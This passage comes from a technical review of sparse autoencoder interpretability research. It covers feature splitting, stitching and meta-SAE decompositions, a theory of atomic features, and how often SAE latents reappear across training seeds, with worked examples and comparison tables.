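Their experiments on French text also fit the explanation. Switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The largest model may have divided the work among several specialized French neurons. Or it may have had several neurons doing the same job, which would make each one less important without dividing any concept.

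A later test found that some neurons were more specialized in larger models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examines "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in independently trained models, here from the Pythia and OPT families. The researchers collected the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of these neurons and recorded the type of document each passage came from. In larger Pythia models, the passages were more concentrated in specialized domains. Neurons without counterparts showed no such shift.

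This supports the view that networks make finer distinctions as they grow, and it does not rely on an SAE. But the test compares whole populations of neurons, which could become more specialized on average because broad neurons divided, or because new specialized neurons joined the shared group while the broad ones stayed unchanged. The paper's model predicts that rarer features become consistent enough to be shared as networks grow, which would produce the second pattern.

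### Latents that add information and latents that save activations

A dictionary can add divisions without a change in the network. Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to distinguish latents that capture something a narrower dictionary missed from those that describe the same information differently. They take one latent from a wide dictionary, add it to a narrow one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information. If it rises, the narrow dictionary already represented much of that information, and the combined dictionary counts it twice.

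The original punctuation example shows how double counting works. The single average latent leaves an error of 0.75 on a comma. Adding the comma latent from the split dictionary raises the error to 1.25, because both latents then fire on commas. Replacing the average latent with all four specific ones reduces the error to zero. Stitching therefore includes a second step that swaps groups of similar latents instead of adding them.

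Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. For GPT-2, they called a latent novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. Simple geometry suggests why this threshold works. Suppose the new latent could reconstruct an input $\mathbf{x}$ on its own, and the old latent already approximates $\mathbf{x}$ as well as it can. If the angle between their directions is $\theta$, the error is $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2(1-\cos^2\theta)$ with the old latent alone and $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2\cos^2\theta$ with both. Adding the new latent stops reducing the error once $\cos\theta$ exceeds 0.71.

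The 657 GPT-2 latents with no close counterpart in the narrower dictionary are novel by this criterion, and they make up 43% of the wider dictionary. When the team compared dictionaries of the same width, only 6% of latents lacked a close match, so chance in training explains little of the difference. Adding all the novel latents to the narrower dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

On inputs that activate the latent for "make sure", the narrower dictionary's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The wider dictionary's error was 2.52 on the same inputs and 2.23 on others, a gap about half as large. The network's activations therefore contained information about this phrase that the narrower dictionary did not capture.

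The other 57% of latents had close counterparts in the narrower dictionary. Swapping them in almost always reduced the number of active latents and improved the reconstruction on average over a full round of swaps, although a typical single swap made it worse. These latents are the better candidates for divisions that come from the dictionary, since their most consistent benefit is greater sparsity.

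However, the boundary is not sharp. A comma latent that came from a split can still fall below 0.7 and count as novel if its comma-specific part is much larger than its shared punctuation part. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a threshold of 0.4 worked better than 0.7, so the simple geometry does not describe every case.

### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the wider dictionary were close to several in the narrower one, which suggests that they combine concepts. A "blue square" latent, for example, would combine "blue" and "square".

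Leask and colleagues looked for combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" took each of 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 dictionary as an input and rebuilt it from a set of 2,304 more basic directions, called meta-latents, using four on average. One latent in the original dictionary responds to Albert Einstein, and its meta-latents include ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with E. A latent for rugby breaks down into meta-latents for sport, sports leagues, Ireland and words that begin with R.

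To check whether the parts were informative, the team then gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, descriptions of a latent's parts and had it choose the matching latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is a fairly easy test because the wrong options were random latents, so descriptions that showed only that a latent concerned science would often be enough to identify it.

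The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a narrow SAE trained directly on the network. Replacing the meta-latents with their closest counterparts from such an SAE reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. This is good evidence that many latents in a wide dictionary share parts, and that a narrower dictionary represents some of those parts separately.

But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so Einstein may be more than a combination of them. In the punctuation example, the parent supplies half of the squared length of each split direction. A meta-SAE that found only the parent would leave the other half unexplained, including the network's own directions for the comma, full stop, question mark and colon. The unexplained 45% in GPT-2 could contain similar features for individual people and things, or just noise from training.

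A meta-SAE, like any other SAE, is trained to produce sparse descriptions, so its meta-latents may be combinations too. Taking a latent apart once therefore does not establish that its parts are indivisible.

### When the number of features levels off

If a dictionary can keep adding divisions, we learn little about the network by counting the dictionary's latents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* compares the problem to measuring a coastline, whose length grows as the ruler gets shorter. In the paper's test of dictionary width and L1 penalties, the networks learned three tasks, each of which was to determine whether four particular bits contained an odd number of ones.

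The researchers trained dictionaries with 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden neurons. They did not simply count the latents that fired. They calculated each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and used

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

as the effective number of features. Four equally active latents give $F = 4$, while one dominant latent and three that barely fire give a value close to 1.

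This number levelled off with an adequate L1 penalty and kept rising with a weak one. The paper interprets the plateau as a measurement of the network's structure and the continued rise as artificial splitting. An L1 weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether, so a plateau also depends on the penalty not being too strong.

A stronger sparsity penalty limited splitting here, even though a sparsity penalty is one of the causes of splitting. The likely reason is that when the penalty is very weak, many latents can represent the same feature or fit small remainders while incurring almost no penalty. The count would then rise even if no broad latent had divided into meaningful parts, and the published counts do not distinguish between the two cases.

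A plateau also doesn't prove that the dictionary has found the network's features. In the original punctuation example, the split dictionary has four equally active latents, so $F = 4$. In the "true" dictionary, the parent has half of the total activation and each of its four children has an eighth, which also gives $F = 4$. $F$ can therefore be stable at the same value for two dictionaries even though only one has a general punctuation feature. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* recommends comparing networks only under identical SAE settings, which is sensible given this limitation.

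### The case for a true list of features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more precise form of Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that networks have a list of true features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few features, which they call atoms, from a fixed list of $M$. At most $K$ atoms are active on any input. They also assume that the atoms' directions are different enough for the active ones to be recoverable from the sum.

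From this they prove that no exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than $K$ active latents. An exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs, and one with exactly $M$ latents that uses at most $K$ on any input must be the original list.

The proof requires the atoms to occur in every combination, with strengths that vary independently. The punctuation example does not meet this condition because its strengths are fixed. If a network's features do vary in this way, the theorem rules out exact shortcuts like the split dictionary.

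Real SAEs have too few latents to represent every atom and reconstruct activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove that a good dictionary of width $m$ still recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the atom occurs, $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all the atoms after the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Wider dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. This guarantee assumes that the SAE allows the correct number of active latents.

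The theory extends to parent and child concepts. If a family has one parent and two children, and their strengths vary, inputs with the first child fill part of a plane that contains the parent's direction and that child's direction. Inputs with the second child fill part of another plane. Each plane needs two latents, so a dictionary with only three must use one of them for both planes. That latent must point in the parent's direction, because it is the only direction the planes share. With only two latents for the family, each would mix the parent's direction with one child's, and the dictionary would lose the general latent.

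This result can hold alongside Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a strict hierarchy, because the two use different losses. Dorrell's loss includes an L1 penalty, which favours mixing the parent into its children. Peng and colleagues minimize reconstruction error and limit only the number of active latents. So even for the same network, whether the general feature survives can depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity.

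### Testing the theory

The researchers tested their predictions on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of 90 million texts, with widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries matched a direction in every wider dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching latents by when they fired instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

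Wider dictionaries also kept a similar number of broad latents while adding more specific ones. This is evidence that widening a dictionary does not make all its latents narrower.

In a second experiment, the team trained SAE dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance, and at most 15% of those matched, usually almost none. Similarity between the collections therefore does not fully explain the overlap among the dictionaries, although many latents still failed to match.

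Some general features disappeared and then returned, which is the most interesting result. The table below shows how often the latent for texts starting with "a" fired on four kinds of beginning.

| Width | Active latents allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

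In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those cases instead. The widest dictionary had both these specific latents and a general one that fired on nearly all the words. Peng and colleagues call the specific latents at the middle width "molecules" because they mix the parent's direction with a child's.

However, the widest dictionary was also allowed four times as many active latents, so the table does not show that width alone restores a lost general feature. When the researchers gave the narrower dictionaries the same allowance, the general feature no longer disappeared and then returned. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

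Comparing directions can also overstate stability. At a width of 2,048, the general "a" latent still pointed almost entirely along the direction the widest dictionary used for "a", but it missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". Matching by direction could count it as the same feature, so the figures based on when latents fire are more informative. Those figures still favour the theory.

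An earlier study, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), found a more mixed pattern in SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific paper summaries. Some latents recurred across widths, but nearest matches became less similar as the width and the number of active latents increased. Single dictionaries also contained "families", in which several specific latents fired together with a general latent but rarely with one another. This shows that general and specific latents can coexist. However, the team linked latents that fired together in as few as about 10% of cases, so many general latents could still have failed to fire on most of the inputs that activated their specific latents.

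The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is guaranteed to recover only about 64 of them, up to a constant factor. In practice, nearly 3,000 directions persisted. Simulations in the paper suggest the guarantee is too conservative, but the high persistence may also have causes the theory does not describe.

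The theory would be hard to refute with current methods because nobody knows $M$ or $K$ for a real model. If a latent doesn't reappear in another dictionary, a supporter can say that the dictionary was too small, the feature too rare or the sparsity wrong. The theory predicts that many latents will persist but sets no minimum share. Its tests also cover only embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as a natural next step.

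### The case for several useful descriptions

Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary width gives a unique, complete and indivisible list of features. They recommend choosing a dictionary for the task at hand. In their experiments, the width at which a single latent best predicted a property, such as the language or sentiment of a text, depended on the dataset. Removing chosen concepts generally worked less well with wider dictionaries, though the decline was uneven. These results show that a wider dictionary is not always more useful, but they came from small SAEs on GPT-2 and do not rule out that such a list of features exists.

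The better argument for this view comes from continuous features such as colour. A dictionary can divide such a feature between latents in different places with almost the same error, much as a circle can be sliced in different places, so the divisions come from the dictionary and not from the network. Peng and colleagues respond that correlations between atomic features can also produce curved structures, and they found small sets of latents that reproduced the structure of dates and colours. This shows that a set of atomic features can describe a curved structure, but another set might describe it equally well.

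The two views are partly compatible. Someone can believe that GPT-2 really distinguishes digits from letters in base64 text without believing that all its concepts belong to one list. Good dictionaries might all contain the common, clearly separate features but divide continuous or strongly correlated ones differently. The evidence so far fits this mixed picture better than the strictest form of either view.

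Several observations would help decide between the views:

| Observation | Result favouring one true list | Result favouring several descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Widths increase, with enough latents allowed to fire | Common latents stop changing, and new ones represent rarer features | Common latents keep dividing |
| Different SAE designs reach similar error and sparsity | The same latents return | Different latents predict the model's behaviour equally well |
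| Several dictionaries describe a continuous feature | The boundaries fall in the same places | The boundaries move |

Researchers can test whether the network has divided a concept by comparing a combination with its parts. For blue squares, they would estimate the contribution of "blue" from other blue shapes and the contribution of "square" from squares of other colours. If the activation for a blue square is just the sum of the two, the separate "blue square" latent comes from the dictionary. If there is a consistent remainder, and removing it changes how the network handles blue squares in particular, the network has a feature for the combination. Retraining the dictionary with another seed would show how much the division depends on chance. Fitting a dictionary to a network with random weights, a control that imaging researchers have used, would show whether the division requires a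 trained network.

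## Do the same features return when a dictionary is trained again?

If a dictionary's latents are features of the network, a second dictionary trained on the same activations with a different random seed should contain them too. In published experiments, the share of latents that return ranges from under 2% to more than 90%. These experiments differ in the width, sparsity and training length of their dictionaries, and in the rule for deciding when two latents are the same. The choice of rule can change the result a great deal.

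### Matching two dictionaries

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers compare every latent in one dictionary with every latent in the other, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They can then pair each latent with its nearest neighbour, in which case several latents may share a partner. Or they can use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose that two small dictionaries have these similarities:

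| | Latent B1 | Latent B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Latent A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both A1 and A2 have B1 as their nearest neighbour. A one-to-one pairing can total either 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 or 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the Hungarian algorithm chooses the second, which does not pair A1 with B1. Such conflicts seem to be rare in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%.

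Most studies treat two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7. This is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. But the threshold still allows the two latents' directions to be up to 46 degrees apart. In the punctuation example, the parent direction $\mathbf{p}$ and the comma direction $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}_1)/\sqrt2$ have a similarity of 0.707, so a general punctuation latent in one run would count as the same feature as a comma latent in the other.

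Paulo and Belrose (2025) use a stricter rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows, and count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. This rule would separate the punctuation feature from the comma feature, because an encoder row that detects all punctuation can point along $\mathbf{p}$ while one that detects commas points along $\mathbf{c}_1$, which is orthogonal to $\mathbf{p}$.

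Other studies report the average similarity of the matched pairs instead of counting those above a threshold. This average can differ from the share of latents that return. If half the latents return exactly and the rest have partners with a similarity of 0.6, the average is 0.80 but only half pass the threshold.

### How many latents return?

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

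Training more dictionaries recovered some of the missing latents, but slowly. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in another run responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

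Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and in those that allowed more active latents, and more overlap after longer training. Absorption is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of low overlap, since absorption is worse when fewer latents can fire. SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This fits the control by Leask and colleagues, in which 94% of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same width. L1 SAEs may overlap more because the penalty favours the solution with the least total activation among those that are equally good under TopK.

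In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should routinely test for it. They report an average matched similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. They also built a synthetic test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. A TopK SAE with the correct width and number of active latents recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

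TopK did better than the standard design here but worse in the GPT-2 comparison. The synthetic test gave TopK an advantage because TopK's limit on active latents was exactly right for every input. Nobody knows the right limit for a language model, and it probably varies between inputs.

The theoretical argument in Song and colleagues depends on a similar match. Suppose that no two codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activation, which is known as the spark condition. Then two dictionaries that reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of examples exactly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem they adapt guarantees this with a suitable set of

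$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples, where $m$ is the dictionary's width. That is 940,800 examples for the synthetic test and more than $10^{360}$ for an SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. Fewer may be enough, and the synthetic test succeeded with 50,000. But the guarantee cannot cover a real SAE, which also does not reconstruct its inputs exactly.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give some independent support for the average of 0.80. They measured an average of 0.81 for TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. These averages are compatible with the shares of 30% and 42% because they measure something different, and the dictionaries also differ in width.

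Two other teams got very different results on the same layer of Pythia-70M. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, and 64% of latents had a match in both of the other dictionaries by decoder direction. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used 16,384 latents and values of $k$ from 40 to 320. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a match by decoder direction, and fewer than 2% had one by the stricter rule.

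The difference in width seems too small to explain this gap, but training length might. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, among latents that matched in both other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied a model with 14.5 million parameters that predicts the next event in a patient's health record. Only 21% of latents recurred across three seeds. The latent that best predicted death in intensive care responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a raised white blood cell count. This pattern looks clinically sensible, but the researchers advise treating individual latents as illustrations rather than robust biomarkers.

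Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that reproducibility was low because the model is small and has a narrow vocabulary. The size explanation is doubtful, since Paulo and Belrose generally found more shared latents in smaller models.

| Study | Model | Width | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder, at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder, at least 0.7 | 42% |
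| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder, above 0.7 | under 2% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | Decoder, at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 16,384 | Decoder, at least 0.7, average over 95 other runs | 75% |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Health-record model | 3,072 | Cosine threshold of 0.7 | 21% |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 4,096 | Average matched similarity | 0.81 |

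### Does more data solve the problem?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference with 25 million tokens or fewer. The share of latents that matched the reference by the stricter rule rose much more slowly:

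| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well before its individual latents have settled. These figures may also overstate how stable latents are when an SAE is retrained from a new seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights.

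In their theory, two runs converge on the same dictionary if the loss has only one best solution and training finds it. If several dictionaries are equally good, more data does not help training choose between them.

### Latents with the same direction can behave differently

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three kinds of similarity. Decoder similarity concerns the directions that two latents add to the reconstruction. Activation similarity concerns when and how strongly they fire:

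$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$ and the sums run over all inputs. Causal similarity concerns how the model's output changes when a researcher removes each latent's contribution.

These measures can disagree completely, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. Two latents that add the same direction on different inputs have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. The scores are reversed for two latents that always fire together but add perpendicular directions. If the rest of the network were linear, causal similarity could never exceed activation similarity, so removing two latents would have similar effects only if they fired on similar inputs.

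Splitting also causes problems for activation similarity. Suppose one latent in the first dictionary splits into four in the second. All four have the same direction as the original, but each fires on a separate set of inputs that accounts for a quarter of the original's total squared activation. The original then has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ with each of the four. A one-to-one comparison of activations would classify it as missing, even though the four together fire exactly when it does.

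Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, which can match one latent to several. Each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. The method distributes the weights of one dictionary among the latents of the other while keeping the total dissimilarity low. In the split above, each of the four latents receives a quarter of the original's weight.

The overlap can also be lopsided. In SAEs trained on a very small language model of children's stories, one latent responded to words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of its weight went to a similar latent in another run, but that share made up only 55% of the second latent's weight.

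The choice of matching method also affected a test of whether the same five SAEs disagreed more on stories about family than on stories about animals. The difference was 15 standard errors from zero with weights based on squared activation and 6.9 with nearest neighbours, but only 1.5 with equal weights and 1.1 with Hungarian matching. Each method estimates a different quantity, so these results do not establish which is best. The difference between topics also did not replicate consistently in larger models.

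Nelson and colleagues found that, on two larger models, dictionaries from separate training runs had similar directions but often activated different latents on the same input. Their TopK SAEs allowed 40 active latents per input. On Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81. But after matching, only 40% of the latents that fired on an input in either dictionary fired in both, which means the dictionaries shared about 23 of their 40 active latents. On DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, the figures were 0.84 and 52%, or about 27 shared latents. A researcher who labelled inputs by their active latents would therefore get substantially different labels from a second run.

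### Does removing a matched latent have the same effect?

Researchers often test or edit a model by ablating a latent, which means subtracting its contribution from the activations and running the later layers on what remains. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether ablating the matching latent from another training run gives the same result. The experiment used everyday photographs and two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each layer and width, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 latents from each and compared them with their Hungarian matches in the other four.

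If $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the change in the model's output from ablating the original latent and $\boldsymbol\delta'$ is the change from ablating its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\boldsymbol\delta' - \boldsymbol\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\boldsymbol\delta\|^2}$$

summed over test images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25.

| Model and layer | Width | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 |
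|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

When Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, no pair passed, so the successes were not due to chance. But the usual similarity threshold of 0.7 was unreliable at DINOv2 layer 6, where 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above it failed.

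A calculation at the edited layer shows why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. If two latents have decoder similarity $c$ and activation similarity $\rho$, and the match fires $r$ times as strongly overall, the relative error between their contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Even with the most favourable strength, the error is $1-(c\rho)^2$, so $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87 to keep the error at or below 0.25. A pair with a decoder similarity of 0.7 therefore fails at this layer even if both latents fire identically. The layer error wrongly predicted the result at the model's output for only 23 to 34 pairs in each set of 2,560, so using it could save researchers from running the later layers for every pair.

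Li trained the SAEs in this experiment on unusually few images (4,000), and unusually many latents fired on each image patch (an average of 552 at DINOv2 layer 6). Larger training sets and sparser dictionaries might give different pass rates.

### Which latents return?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small and estimated how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

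Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to the surface form of text. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and a "phrase" for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones.

To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, the team switched off groups of each, using four times as many unstable latents because they fire less often. Removing the unstable latents had a modest effect on reconstruction and next-word prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Two dictionaries can therefore differ in many latents and still share most of what matters for the output.

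Suvorikova and colleagues found that disagreement was similarly concentrated in GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a small story model. They ranked latents by squared activation and measured how much each group contributed to the total mismatch between runs. The strongest latents, which supplied half of the squared activation, accounted for 16% to 29% of the mismatch. The weakest, which supplied a tenth, accounted for 28% to 40%. The better agreement among strong latents is little help to someone studying a rare concept, such as an uncommon disease, because its latent may well be among the weak ones.

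Lim and colleagues tried to predict which latents would return without training more dictionaries. Their SAEs on Pythia-70M differed greatly with the number of active latents:

| Active latents ($k$) | Latents that fired regularly | Latents found in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Only about 16% of the latents that fired at $k = 256$ were stable, so the many unused latents do not fully explain the collapse. The activations have 512 dimensions, so a limit of 256 active latents may be too loose to favour one dictionary over another. A limit can also be too tight, which Peng and colleagues found can cause splitting.

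At $k = 64$, a classifier using six statistics from a single run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone. The best single statistic, at 82%, was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The test excluded latents that returned in only one of the other two runs, which made the task easier.

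The classifier worked nearly as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, after which it ranked latents correctly 77% of the time.

Crowded latents were more likely to return. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a crowded region would give each run more freedom to choose different directions. They checked whether the matches were merely nearby directions that passed the 0.7 threshold. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. This suggests most of these matches are real.

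### How splitting makes runs disagree

Splitting leads to instability when there are several equally good ways to divide a feature. Suppose the dictionary in the original punctuation example has two latents, only one of which can fire on each input. It must put the comma, full stop, question mark and colon into two groups. All seven ways to do this have the same error. The table assumes that training is equally likely to find any of the best groupings.

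| Latents | Squared error | Equally good groupings | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 6 | 17% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Splitting can therefore be stable. Once the dictionary has a latent for each mark, every run that finds the best solution finds the same one. The four latents are also crowded, since each has a similarity of 0.5 with the others. Completed splits like this might be one reason crowded latents tend to return. A continuous feature has no such natural stopping point, because the slices of a circle fit equally well wherever they start.

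The two-latent case also shows that comparing decoder directions can miss a disagreement between runs. One run might group the comma with the full stop and the question mark with the colon, while another groups the comma with the question mark and the full stop with the colon. Each latent then has a similarity of 0.83 with a latent in the other run, because all the directions contain the parent. Every latent passes the 0.7 threshold, but none fires on the same pair of marks as any latent in the other run.

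Whichever grouping a run produces, its directions lie within the same four-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable directions rarely returned, but the subspace they spanned in one run described the unstable directions of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own subspaces did. They conclude that seed dependence often comes from dividing a shared region differently, not from random noise.

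However, the shared region is large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable directions occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of a random direction. Finding the same subspace in another run is good evidence that the unstable directions are not spread evenly, but it does little to narrow down the underlying features.

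Even when two runs share a subspace, one run's latents may not be able to replace the other's. Li tried to reproduce the effect of each latent with a combination of up to eight latents from another run, and then with a weighted sum of all of them. In the most stable setting, the weighted sum raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 latents with weak matches, and among these the weighted sum succeeded at most 11 times.

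The punctuation example suggests a reason, which is that the two runs divide the inputs differently as well as the directions. In the second run, the comma latent also fires on the question mark and the full-stop latent also fires on the colon, so no weighted sum of that run's latents is active on the comma and full stop alone.

### Penalizing large weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the SAE's weights to make training favour simpler solutions:

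$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\|_2^2 + \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\|_2^2\right)$$

The decoder directions have a fixed length, so in practice the penalty affects only the encoder. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that passed the stricter matching rule from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at $k = 40$. A 35% share of those is about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty, so the number of reproducible latents rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary one trained at that smaller width.

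They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change the generated text. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalized SAE, because an automatic method could not produce valid descriptions of them. Counting those latents as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%.

### Pooling several dictionaries

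Gerasimov and colleagues instead train several ordinary SAEs and pool their latents. They remove near-duplicates, estimate how often each remaining latent reappears, and use the 16,384 most reliable ones to initialize a new SAE, which they then train briefly.

The resulting dictionary contained few unstable latents, even when it was built from a modest number of source SAEs. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and performed competitively on SAEBench. A dictionary made from the least reliable latents reconstructed activations much worse. These results suggest that making a dictionary more stable need not harm reconstruction.

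The method takes a lot of compute because it requires several complete training runs. Its results are also partly circular, since the researchers select latents for the property they later measure. When they trained a pool of reliable latents further, some of the latents moved towards less reproducible directions. Some of the latents that pooling removes evidently still help lower the loss.

### Constraining the dictionary to have one solution

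Nelson and colleagues try to make the solution unique. Their main condition concerns latents that occur together. For the combinations of latents that appear in real codes, it requires

$$(1-\delta)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2 \le \|\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{D}$ is the dictionary, $\mathbf{z}$ is a code that uses those latents, and $\delta$ is small. This keeps different codes from producing nearly the same activation. A dictionary with latents for the parent, the comma and their combination would violate the condition if all three were in use. It could represent a comma with the parent and comma latents, each at strength 1, or with the combined latent at strength $\sqrt2$. The difference between these codes has a squared length of 4 but produces no change in the activation.

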